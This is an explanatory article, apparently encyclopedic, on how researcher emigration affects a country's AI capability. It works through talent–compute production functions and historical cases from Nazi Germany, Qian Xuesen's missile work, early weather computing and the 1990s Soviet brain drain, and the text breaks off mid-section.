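# Researcher emigration and national AI capability

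## What a country needs to build AI, and what emigration takes away

Researcher emigration is the movement of scientists and engineers out of the country that trained or employed them. Economists call it a brain drain when a country loses more skilled people to emigration than it gains from immigration. This concern is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has intensified it because few people know how to build the most capable systems, and employers in a handful of countries compete to hire them. AI development also requires specialised computer chips in quantities that most countries cannot match, and without chips even excellent researchers can do little. The damage from losing researchers therefore depends partly on what other resources the country has.

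### Talent, compute and capital

Talent means the researchers and engineers able to develop AI systems, weighted by skill where the data allow. They choose the data a model learns from, design the model, decide which experiments to run and keep thousands of chips working together during training. Compute is the processing power for research, training and running models, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) to improve its outputs. This takes a huge amount of arithmetic, and each answer from the finished model takes some more. Capital is the money that pays for chips, power, buildings and salaries.

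*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) argues that machines had so far produced nothing until labour employed them. Researchers also depend on machines, since most of the compute at a leading company goes into finding out what works. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training runs behind released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat it for a fraction of the cost. A researcher who emigrates presumably takes some of that knowledge along, though colleagues who stay behind still know what they learned together.

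Capital helps a country build AI only if it can secure the chips and people it needs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI can turn that money into capability because suppliers are willing and allowed to sell to it. Export controls, government limits on selling particular goods abroad, can leave a country with plenty of money but no legal seller of advanced chips. The country can still try smuggling chips, renting foreign machines or using weaker domestic chips, but each dollar then buys less compute. A higher salary may also fail to keep an engineer who expects to be conscripted.

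Almost no country can escape this dependence by building the whole AI supply chain at home. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* after examining the chain from minerals and energy to chips, models and applications. According to the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer, however much it spends. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries.

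### Using AI and building it

"AI capability" can mean that people in a country use AI, that its firms and universities build competent models of their own, or that its developers build frontier models, the most capable at a given time. A country can do very well at one of these and poorly at another. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the first quarter of 2026, the highest rate anywhere. The United States came 21st with 31.3%, although Microsoft also ranks it first in AI infrastructure and frontier models.

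Losing researchers probably does little harm to a country's ability to use AI. People can pay for foreign models, and firms can download and run open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. The country still needs engineers to adapt those models for its hospitals or tax offices, but more people can do that than can invent new training methods.

Building competent domestic models requires more, but not a whole supply chain. Singapore has built SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages, without making any cutting-edge AI chips. India has its own language models and relies heavily on American chips and cloud services. CSET argues that adopting AI quickly can matter more than making it at home for countries behind the frontier, and oiip thinks countries can achieve "strategically sufficient" AI without building frontier models. Both arguments depend on access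 to good models from abroad, which foreign companies and governments could restrict.

The line between competence and the frontier is a matter of judgement. Help Net Security's *The next tech divide is written in AI diffusion* reported that Microsoft counted seven countries with frontier-level models in late 2025: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. The count is generous because it includes models that trailed the American leader by months. Anyone claiming that emigration has or hasn't hurt a country's AI needs to specify which kind of capability they mean, since losing a few hundred specialists could end an attempt at the frontier without the general public noticing.

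### Talent as a stock

A country's talent behaves like water in a tank with several pipes:

*next year's talent = this year's talent + new graduates + arrivals from abroad − emigrants − people who leave the field*

An imaginary country with 10,000 AI researchers trains 900 more and attracts 100 from abroad each year, while 600 emigrate and 400 move to other work. The total stays at 10,000 even though 6% of researchers emigrate every year. If emigration doubles, the total falls by 600 in the first year. It falls by the same amount if emigration stays at 600 but 1,000 people, instead of 400, leave research for banking or office work. Economists call this loss to other work an internal brain drain, and it does not appear in border statistics. The retention rate, which is the share of researchers educated in a country who later work there, is also incomplete because it leaves out arrivals trained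 elsewhere.

The chance of going abroad can also draw more people into training than eventually leave. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such cases in a review of studies on how skilled emigration affects the countries people leave. Between 2000 and 2006, while the United States was issuing more visas to foreign nurses, 26,835 nurses left the Philippines for the United States and the Philippines licensed 113,775 new ones. Indian students likewise took up computer science in larger numbers when American work visas became easier to get.

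Advanced AI research may not see the same gain. The Philippine gain depended on private colleges that could add places quickly, whereas a doctorate takes years and needs a supervisor, who may also have emigrated. Batista and colleagues note that people who flee conflict, recession or repression are less likely to invest in firms at home afterwards. Even without such crises, emigration can do harm in the first years. As graduates left the eastern European countries that had joined the European Union, labour costs there rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, and the damage faded only as firms adjusted.

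### Who leaves, and whom they would have taught

Counting researchers treats them all as equal, but their output is very unequal. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, studied 144,314 Polish scientists over thirty years. In most fields and periods, the most productive 10% accounted for between a third and more than half of all output. Their measure gives much more weight to articles in prestigious journals, which increases the concentration. Output was also spread more evenly in computing and mathematics than in most fields, and journal rankings suit AI poorly because AI researchers publish so much of their work at conferences. Still, output is also concentrated in other counts, such as an Italian one cited in *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024), in which 12% of scientists produced 35% of the national total.

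Suppose 10% of a country's researchers produce 30% of its results. If a representative 10% of researchers leave, the country loses about 10% of its research. If the top 10% leave, it loses 30%, but the official headcount falls by the same amount in both cases. Such a difference between leavers and stayers is called selection. Selection can also reduce the loss, when the most established researchers have the most reason to stay.

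Adding up what emigrants achieve abroad overstates what their home countries lose, because some of that achievement depends on where they work. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025) reviews a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which International Mathematical Olympiad medallists who moved to the United States became up to six times as productive as equally talented medallists who stayed home. Had the emigrants stayed, their home countries would have gained much less than what they produced in the United States.

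Some of the harm takes years to appear, because senior researchers also teach. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) tracks 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The professors joined or founded companies rather than emigrating, but their students still lost a teacher. When more tenured professors had left four to six years before a class graduated, fewer of its members founded AI companies (nearly 5% fewer for a one-standard-deviation rise in departures), and those companies raised about 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. The most likely reason is that those students had already learned from the professor. A teacher's departure therefore removes one researcher immediately and reduces the number of well-trained graduates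 several years later, an effect that a two-year study would mostly miss.

### How the loss depends on compute

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one for AI research:

**F = [γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ**

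F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for research, and L is labour, which here means talent. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to talent. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other, and r is shorthand for an expression in σ. If both inputs double, F doubles.

When σ is below 1, talent and compute are complements, so each is worth more when the other is plentiful. As σ approaches zero, the scarcer input sets the output, and more of the other adds nothing. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so clever experimental design can replace a good deal of computation. When σ is exactly 1, the formula above is undefined because r is zero, and a simpler one replaces it: F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

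In an example with invented numbers, the inputs have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and both start at 1, so output is also 1. Then 10% of the talent leaves.

With σ = 1, output is the square root of K × L. The departures reduce it from 1 to √0.9, or 0.949, a loss of about 5%. If compute had already fallen by 90%, the departures would reduce output from 0.316 to 0.300, also a loss of about 5%. Emigration therefore reduces output by the same proportion at any level of compute.

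With σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 2KL/(K + L). If compute is intact, losing 10% of the talent still reduces output by about 5%. If the country first loses 90% of its compute, output falls by 82%, to 0.182. Losing the same 10% of talent then lowers output only to 0.180, a further drop of about 1%, because most of the researchers were already short of compute.

| Elasticity (σ) | Compute left | Output before departures | Output after departures | Loss from departures |
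|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.947 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.182 | 0.180 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.949 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.316 | 0.300 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.949 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.433 | 0.400 | 7.6% |

The harm done by emigration depends on which input is scarce. If the inputs are complements, a country short of chips loses little when some researchers leave, while a country with plenty of chips loses a lot. With ten times the starting compute and σ = 0.5, the loss from the same departures is about 9%. If the inputs are substitutes (bottom rows), the pattern reverses, because a country short of chips depends more on its researchers. The value of σ is unsettled (Whitfill and Wu's own two estimates are 2.58 and roughly zero). *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a value of 1, and warns that if scientists are harder to replace than that,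 the best investment plan might put more money into scientists.

The same calculation can also account for leavers being more productive than average. If the 10% who leave did 30% of the work, L falls to 0.7, and with σ = 0.5 the loss is about 18% when compute is intact and 4% after the chip shortage. These figures measure lost research effort, which determines how fast AI methods improve, so a 5% loss means slower progress, not a model that is 5% worse. Whitfill and Wu were also writing about companies. Treating a country as one big laboratory assumes that when people leave an employer, the chips they used go to someone else who can use them.

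### Separating emigration from its causes

The conditions that drive researchers to leave in large numbers usually also damage science directly. The war in Ukraine destroyed research infrastructure, displaced scientists and cut domestic funding at the same time, according to Ganguli and MacGarvie. Sanctions can push engineers to leave and also cut off equipment and foreign partners, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of emigration on Russia since 2022. After a funding collapse, some scientists emigrate, and those who stay lack the money to run their laboratories.

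Poor conditions at home can also cause emigration. Batista and colleagues give the example of poor countries where many doctors emigrate and public health is bad. The departures may have worsened health, bad conditions may have driven the doctors out, or political instability may have caused both. In AI, a shortage of compute may itself cause departures, since Gofman and Jin list better computing resources among the things that draw professors to companies. Anyone who then compares output before and after the departures will blame them for the effects of the shortage.

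The illustration with σ = 0.5 shows how much the loss attributed to emigration can depend on the order of events. Output falls from 1.000 to 0.180 when a country loses 90% of its compute and 10% of its talent. If the researchers leave before the chips are lost, their departure reduces output by 0.053. If they leave afterward, it reduces output by 0.002. There is therefore no single correct share of the fall to assign to emigration, but one can ask how much the country would have produced if the same people had stayed and everything else had happened as it did.

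A good comparison therefore needs two groups with the same compute, funding and access to foreign colleagues, only one of which lost people. It has to account for how productive the leavers were before they left, follow both groups long enough for the loss of teachers to have an effect, and measure outcomes in the home country. Researchers approximate this in several ways. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one, assuming both would otherwise have moved in parallel. A regression discontinuity study compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as the score needed to win a grant. Other studies use a natural experiment, an event that the people studied did not control and that affected some places but not others. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used Nazi Germany's expulsion of mathematics professors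 as a natural experiment to measure what good teachers do for doctoral students.

Gofman and Jin ran a simpler check by looking at start-ups in other areas of information technology. If general trouble at a university had driven out its AI professors and also discouraged its students, those start-ups should have suffered too, and they did not. Such checks are harder to find for whole countries, because war and sanctions leave few unaffected groups to compare with. Even a clean result from one country may not apply to another. If talent and compute are complements, an estimate from a country with plenty of machines will overstate the damage in one that has just lost them.

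## Scientists driven out or recruited away, 1933 to the 1960s

On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the German civil service. Most professors were civil servants, and further ordinances covered the rest. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers, or about 15%. The dismissals work as a natural experiment because the government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, regardless of whether a department's research was already declining.

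### Losing people and losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how losing scientists to the expulsions and losing laboratories to Allied bombing during the Second World War affected the output of German and Austrian science departments over decades. The bombs destroyed some departments' buildings and missed others. Bomber crews could not pick out a chemistry institute from the streets around it, so the damage had little to do with the quality of a department's work.

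In most wars, it is hard to separate the effects of losing scientists from those of losing facilities. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that after Russia's 2022 full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 22% of the country's top universities had suffered physical destruction and about 5% of its most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. The number of Ukrainian research papers fell by about 10%.

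In the German and Austrian departments, losing 10% of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of the buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after the first loss and to the 48th after the second. The difference was larger in the long run. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

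Leading mathematicians were harder to replace than buildings, partly for administrative reasons. Waldinger explains in his work on mathematics departments that the German states had formally retired the professors they expelled and did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary for the same chair. Suitable candidates without a post were also scarce, so most vacancies took years to fill. The people departments did appoint were weaker than those they had appointed before, and Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, attribute the lasting decline to these weaker appointments. The damage was much greater where the government had expelled star scientists, because successful scientists attract others.

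The fourfold difference between the effects of losing people and losing buildings is partly due to selection, because the government expelled a stronger than average group of scientists, while bombs destroyed good and bad laboratories alike. The 41 mathematics professors dismissed in 1933 and 1934 were 18% of the total, but they accounted for 47% of the profession's output when Waldinger weighted papers by citations. They were also younger than the professors who stayed (43 on average, against 50), so they had more working years ahead of them. Losing a more typical 10% of scientists would probably have done less harm.

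### Students and colleagues left behind

Waldinger had earlier used the same expulsions to study who else is harmed when a scientist leaves. His study of doctoral students covers the 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, and when the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 about mathematics there, Hilbert replied that there was really none any more. Berlin lost 5 of its 13 mathematicians, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

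Students in departments that lost their best professors did much worse. When the average quality of a department's professors, measured by citations, fell by one standard deviation, a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal fell by 13 percentage points (the overall rate was 24%). The chance of ever becoming a full professor fell by 10 percentage points (the overall rate was 19%), and lifetime citations fell by 6.3 (the average was 11). Nazi policies towards universities in general cannot easily explain this, since they applied to every department.

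For the professors who kept their posts, by contrast, losing colleagues in the same department did not reduce productivity, even when those colleagues were very good. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found this by tracking physicists, chemists and mathematicians up to 1938. His explanation, in another version of the paper, is that professors, unlike young researchers, already belong to a professional network outside their own university and can carry on working with people elsewhere.

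Professors did become less productive when they lost a co-author. An early draft of the study (Waldinger 2008) estimated that losing an average co-author reduced a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Scientists whose last paper with the expelled co-author was more than four years old saw no drop. The published article's abstract does not include the co-author result, so that result deserves somewhat less confidence than the finding about departments.

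These results are compatible with the long decline of whole departments, because a department can fall behind even if every remaining professor works as well as before. It loses the expelled scientists' own work, and its new appointments are weaker. But the reassuring result about colleagues may not apply to AI. Mathematicians of the 1930s wrote together so rarely that Waldinger could not estimate a co-author effect for them. Research in almost every field has since moved to teams, as Ganguli and MacGarvie describe, so a departure today is more likely to break up a collaboration.

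### What the United States gained

Universities in Germany and Austria dismissed 93 chemists between 1933 and 1941, of whom 26 went on to work in the United States and another 26 in Britain. Moser and colleagues measured the effect on American invention by comparing two groups of US patent classes: 60 in which the émigrés to America had patented, and 106 in which the only German and Austrian academic chemists with patents were ones who had not moved to America. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others, and it stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

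To test whether the émigrés had moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, Moser and colleagues ran a second analysis based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to think about American prospects. This gave an increase of 71%. The higher figure suggests that the émigrés ended up in less promising fields than they could have worked in, and some historical evidence supports this. For example, the chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimates fall most when the analysis accounts for each patent class's earlier growth trend, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

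The émigrés themselves patented little. Thirteen of them obtained 157 American patents between 1920 and 1970. The increase in patenting came from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 patent classes. Inventors already in those fields did not become more productive (American mathematicians even published less after Soviet émigrés joined their fields in the 1990s). People who had invented with an émigré became especially active after 1940, so much of the benefit took years to arrive, as one would expect if it depended on teaching.

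The 26 professors deserve only part of the credit for this. They were part of a much larger migration that included about 2,400 academics, and younger German chemists who were not yet professors worked in the same fields. The newcomers also arrived in a country with large chemical companies and well-equipped laboratories, and a poorer country might have gained much less from the same chemists.

### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

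Patents contain little information about the refugee physicists who helped build the atomic bomb, because their work was secret. The dates of first weapons tests are known, however, and they are the main evidence in the best-known case of a scientist the United States lost.

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese aerodynamicist, moved to the United States in 1935, took his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the American government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist, which he denied. It then kept him from leaving until 1955, when it let him go during talks about Americans held in China. In 1956 China set up a missile research institute, the Fifth Academy, with Qian as its first director. Most of its early staff were new graduates who knew nothing about missiles, and Qian taught them himself.

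China launched its first ballistic missile in November 1960. A missile of its own design failed in 1962 and succeeded in 1964. In 1966 China fired a missile with a nuclear warhead, and in 1970 it launched a satellite.

Qian had a great deal of help, though people often tell this as a story about what a single scientist can do for a country. The government gave missiles and nuclear weapons priority for money, materials and graduates when China was very poor. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to supply sample missiles, drawings and advisers, and the missile that flew in 1960 was a copy of the Soviet R-2. Other Chinese scientists had also returned from abroad.

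The Soviet Union's withdrawal of its advisers in August 1960 provides a partial test. Qian stayed, the copied missile flew about three months later, and a Chinese design followed within four years. China could therefore continue without Soviet advisers once it had Soviet designs to learn from. The opposite case, Soviet help without Qian, never happened, but the hydrogen bomb that China tested in 1967 gives a rough hint of how it might have gone. Yu Min, one of the bomb's leading designers, had never studied abroad, although many of his colleagues had.

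Qian probably saved China time because he knew what a working missile laboratory looked like, which specialists it needed and what they had to learn. Such knowledge is very useful to a government that has already decided to fund missiles but of little use otherwise, so Qian and the state's money were complements in the production function. The United States had many other rocket engineers and put its first intercontinental missile into service in 1959 without him. One scientist's move can therefore greatly help the country he joins while doing little harm to the one he leaves.

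### Forecasting the weather by computer

Early computer weather forecasting resembles AI more closely, because it needed both people with rare skills and rare machines. The idea of predicting the weather by solving physical equations dates from 1904, but nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough by hand. In 1950 a group that included the meteorologist Jules Charney and John von Neumann made the first computer forecasts on ENIAC, a machine built for the US Army. Von Neumann was among the mathematicians expelled from German universities, and the most cited of them. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so a useful service required faster machines.

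Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, traces what five countries did next.

| Country | First computer dedicated to forecasting | First regular computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |

Sweden's lead owed much to Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish-American who had held senior posts in American meteorology. After the war, the Swedish government created a chair for him in Stockholm, and he returned and invited many of his foreign colleagues to join him. Sweden had meant to buy American computers, but in 1948 the State Department signalled that it would tightly control their export, so the Swedes built their own. Their second machine, BESK, drew heavily on von Neumann's design at Princeton. It was running by December 1953 and was briefly the fastest computer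 in the world. Sweden's civilian weather service doubted that Rossby's method was ready, so he persuaded the air force to pay for computing time. The air force used his forecasts in a large military exercise in 1954.

Japan had researchers working on computer forecasting years before its weather service had a computer. Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University published papers on the subject in 1950, while many of its graduate students worked as tutors to support themselves. The weather service did not receive money for a computer until 1959, when it bought an American IBM 704 and began regular forecasts. By the early 1960s, almost a dozen of Syono's students had left for American universities. One of the Tokyo students who emigrated, Syukuro Manabe, later shared a Nobel Prize for climate models he developed on American computers. Yang blames the departures on poor career prospects at the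 Japanese weather service and a generous American immigration policy. A lack of money therefore held back Japanese forecasting directly and also drove people away. The emigration did not stop Japan from starting regular forecasts once the computer arrived, though it may well have reduced the country's later research.

In four of the five countries, regular forecasts began in the same year that the country got its dedicated computer. Yang notes how closely the dates match, but compute may have been less of a bottleneck than this suggests. A government that believed in computer forecasting was also more likely to buy a computer, so the purchase may partly reflect enthusiasm that would have helped anyway.

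In Britain, having a computer was not enough to bring about regular computer forecasts. The country had strong meteorologists and wartime experience with computers, but its weather service had to borrow machines until 1959, and the one it then acquired was about a fortieth as fast as Japan's. Reginald Sutcliffe, who led the research, preferred a more realistic model of the atmosphere that needed more computation, and he was unenthusiastic about machines replacing forecasters. John Mason became director in 1965 and within about a month announced regular computer forecasts, although his staff had asked for another six to twelve months. Mason's determination was not the only reason, since by then the service also had a computer some 200 times faster than its first.

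### Equipment that anyone could replace

A mathematician in 1933 needed a library and a blackboard, and even a chemist's laboratory was modest compared with a modern AI data centre, so losing equipment could do only limited harm to many of the departments Waldinger studied. Science now relies much more on large, expensive machines. Ganguli and MacGarvie give particle accelerators as an example and expect large-scale AI research to move further in the same direction.

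The bombed departments could also buy replacement equipment. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition, 2021), a study of laboratory disasters, found that scientists recovered quickly if they had lost only generic equipment. AI chips are generic in this sense, because a developer whose chips burn can install more of the same model. An export ban prevents such replacement. Sweden escaped American controls within about five years by building a computer as good as any in the world. Hardly any country could do the same with advanced AI chips, so the small and temporary effect of bombing in Waldinger's data probably understates what a country loses when it can no longer buy them.

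## The Soviet brain drain of the 1990s

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its scientists lost most of their funding just as they gained the freedom to emigrate. The state had paid for about 97% of Soviet science, and about three-quarters of the resources had gone to the military. Russia inherited most of this system without the money to run it. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) reports that federal spending on civilian science fell from 1.03% of national output in 1991 to 0.54% in 1992 and 0.28% in 1998. Because the economy was also shrinking, the amount spent fell by about four-fifths.

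Institute directors almost stopped buying equipment so that they could keep paying salaries. Even so, scientists came to earn less than workers in every branch of the economy except culture and the arts. In the early 1990s, the new Russian state also removed many of the obstacles that had limited Soviet scientists' travel abroad to officially approved exchanges (Shiltsev, 2025, *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists*).

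Russian scientists chose whether to leave, unlike those Germany dismissed in 1933. Many left because of the same poverty that was damaging the work of colleagues who stayed.

### How many scientists left

Nobody knows exactly how many scientists emigrated, and Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, describes the estimates as varying "so widely that they are almost meaningless". Dezhina and Graham found estimates ranging from 7,000 to 40,000 researchers for 1993 to 1996 alone. The Russian science ministry counted about 2,000 permanent emigrants a year between 1991 and 1996, and 1,200 to 1,400 a year after that.

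Part of the disagreement is about what counts as leaving. The ministry's figures exclude people who went abroad on temporary contracts, and in 1997 and 1998 another 4,000 to 5,000 researchers a year were working abroad on such contracts. Many of these stays became permanent, so a physicist who left on a one-year contract in 1993 and never came back could be missing from the ministry's count.

Shiltsev estimates that 15,000 to 20,000 researchers, about 5% of the total, emigrated permanently over the 1990s and 2000s, and that around 30% of them settled in the United States, which would be at most 6,000 people. Ganguli (2014), in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge*, uses the 2000 American census to reach a higher estimate of close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers arriving in the 1990s. Both figures can be right if many of the engineers had never worked in research. A total in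 the low tens of thousands fits most of the evidence.

Far more researchers left science for other work in Russia than emigrated. Dezhina and Graham report an estimate that for every scientist who emigrated in the early 1990s, ten others moved to another part of the Russian economy. Shiltsev estimates that about half of all researchers left the profession, and his figures give the same ratio. Employment in research and development fell by 56% between 1990 and 1998. Retirements and deaths account for some of that fall, and emigration could explain only a small part.

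More scientists left research for other work in Russia than emigrated, because emigrating required a foreign employer, a visa and usually another language. A scientist who could not live on an institute salary could take a job in a Moscow bank or trading company without any of these. Many stayed on their institute's staff list as "ghost members", which directors tolerated, so official headcounts understate the internal brain drain. According to one anecdotal estimate, only about a tenth of Russia's researchers were really working full time in science.

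### Who went abroad

Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays* follows more than 15,000 Russian scientists who were publishing in the top Soviet journals just before the Soviet Union collapsed. The emigrants were younger than those who stayed, more often men, and more productive. They were also more likely to come from Moscow and to have coauthored a paper with someone outside the Soviet Union. Foreign universities could judge these scientists more easily than equally good ones whose work they had never seen.

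The type of emigrant changed over the decade. Dezhina and Graham describe a first group of internationally known scientists, about 70% of whom continued in research abroad. Only 20% to 40% of those who left in 1992 and 1993, when emigration peaked, stayed in science. Russian research lost the others too, but they did not add to research abroad. Later in the decade, more biologists, programmers and graduate students left.

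The best figures on the quality of emigrants come from mathematics. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, identified 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated. The emigrants made up 8.6% of the group but wrote about 15% of its papers between 1978 and 1991, and those papers account for about a third of the citations. The citation figure probably exaggerates the difference, because the database counted only citations made after 2000, when emigrants' earlier work may have become better known. The mathematicians who chose the United States were slightly older than those who stayed, so the general pattern of younger researchers emigrating does not hold for every field and destination.

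This selection affects the comparison between emigration and internal brain drain. Suppose that 5% of Russia's researchers emigrated and another 50% left research for other work. If the emigrants were about twice as productive as the average researcher, as the mathematicians nearly were by number of papers, emigration removed about 10% of the country's output. Internal brain drain removed more than that unless the people who changed jobs had been less than a fifth as productive as average, which is hard to believe. If the emigrants were four times as productive, as the mathematicians were by citations, emigration removed 20%. It was then the larger loss if those who changed jobs had been less than 40% as productive as average, which is quite possible. Internal brain drain was a much larger loss in people and probably in papers, but the two may have been close for the most influential work.

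Emigration probably had its greatest effect in basic research, most of which was run by the Academy of Sciences, because the Academy employed many of the scientists whom foreign universities wanted. Russian government estimates cited in Ganguli's *Immigration & Ideas* show that the Academy lost only 6.5% of its researchers between 1991 and 1993, compared with 31% in industrial research and 35% in higher education. The Academy's figure understates its losses because it includes ghost members, who were still on the rolls but no longer worked there. Even so, the Academy lost fewer people to other jobs.

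### The particle physicists

Particle physicists were unusually well placed to leave because many already knew people abroad who could offer them work when funding ran out at home. Their research depended on accelerators, which were so expensive that countries had long shared them. Soviet institutes had worked with Fermilab, the American accelerator laboratory near Chicago, since 1972, and with CERN, its European counterpart. Shiltsev estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 Russian specialists in particle physics, nuclear physics and related subjects emigrated, equal to 5% to 7% of the world's researchers in these fields.

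The scientists who emigrated did well abroad. For years, scientists from the former Soviet Union have made up about 6% to 7% of the new fellows that the American Physical Society elects in the relevant divisions. This is good evidence that the emigrants were able, but it doesn't show how much physics the United States would have done without them, since others might have filled the same posts.

Russia retained some of these physicists' knowledge. The emigrants found equipment and publications for former colleagues, supervised students jointly with them and set up shared projects. For experiments at several of the largest accelerators in the 1990s and 2000s, Shiltsev counted 62 authors who had emigrated and 82 who still worked at institutes in the former Soviet Union. Russian institutes that could no longer afford their own experiments could still contribute to those run by others, and an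 emigrant might arrange this.

### Research and teaching in Russia afterwards

The mathematicians who stayed published somewhat less than before. In Borjas and Doran's data they averaged 8.1 papers each in the fourteen years to 1991 and 7.6 in the seventeen years from 1992, a decline of about 23% in papers per year. The output of American mathematicians active in the same period fell by about 16%, probably largely because they were getting older. But the typical Soviet mathematician who stayed published only one paper in those seventeen years, so the average depends on a minority who kept publishing. Mathematics also needs less equipment than any other science, so the damage was presumably worse in chemistry or experimental physics, where an institute might be unable to replace a broken instrument.

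The training of new researchers suffered for longer. The share of researchers under 40 fell from 33% in 1994 to 26% in 1998. In regions and fields that lost more scientists to emigration, fewer people began and finished doctorates, possibly because there were fewer good supervisors. The prospect of going abroad therefore did not produce a gain in training like the one among nurses in the Philippines. Many older scientists did not try to keep young ones in Russia. In a survey that Dezhina and Graham cite, half of the older researchers thought young scientists should work abroad for a time, 9% thought they should leave for good, and 21% thought they should try to make a career in Russia.

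Comparing Russian scientists with one another can separate the effects of emigration from those of the funding collapse, because they all lived through the collapse but lost different colleagues. Borjas and Doran did this in *Which Peers Matter* (2015). For each mathematician who stayed, they calculated the share who had emigrated from each of three groups: people working on the same topics, people in the same department, and co-authors.

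A simple comparison could still mislead, because a mathematician whose colleagues all received foreign job offers was probably already in a strong group. Borjas and Doran therefore compared mathematicians by the share of their colleagues who had Jewish surnames. Jewish mathematicians were more than twice as likely to emigrate (17.4% against 7.8%), because Israel offered them citizenship and they had faced discrimination in the Soviet Union. Mathematicians choosing research topics or co-authors in the 1980s could not have foreseen this difference in emigration.

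Losing people who worked on the same topics helped the mathematicians who stayed. They published about 7% more papers a year when another 10% of those people emigrated. They also published more in leading international journals, so the gain was not only due to freed space in Russian journals. Soviet scientists had often waited years for someone in a research post to retire, and emigration opened these posts sooner. Losing colleagues in the same department had no consistent effect, which matches Waldinger's finding for German professors.

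Losing co-authors to emigration made no difference to the average mathematician's output, but it reduced the output of those who had worked with the very best. Among the 5% of remaining mathematicians with the strongest co-authors, output fell by about 8% for each 10% of co-authors who emigrated. These mathematicians also wrote fewer papers that did not involve the emigrants, so the loss of joint work does not fully explain the decline. Borjas and Doran suggest that they also lost the everyday conversations in which a very good mathematician passes on ideas.

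These results do not measure the total effect on Russia. They leave out what the emigrants would have written at home, and some of the gain to those who stayed may have been a transfer from researchers in other fields, because a post that opened in one field did not open in another. But they show that a country's loss can be smaller than the emigrants' own output when people at home are waiting to take their jobs.

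The emigrants' reasons for leaving are also a reason not to blame emigration for all of the loss to Russian science. In a survey of researchers in 2000, more than half named low pay as a reason to emigrate, and about 30% named the shortage of equipment. A physicist who had stayed in Moscow in 1993 would still have had a tiny salary and ageing instruments, and might well have left science for a job in a bank. If Russia had closed its borders again without restoring its research budgets, it would probably have kept only a fraction of the work that the emigrants went on to do abroad. The grants that the financier George Soros gave to scientists who stayed are a more direct test of what money could do.

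### American mathematicians and the new arrivals

Of the 1,051 mathematicians who emigrated, 336 went to the United States. Borjas and Doran studied whether their arrival made American mathematicians more productive. The effect was hard to predict because the newcomers brought methods that Americans had never learned but also competed with them for jobs.

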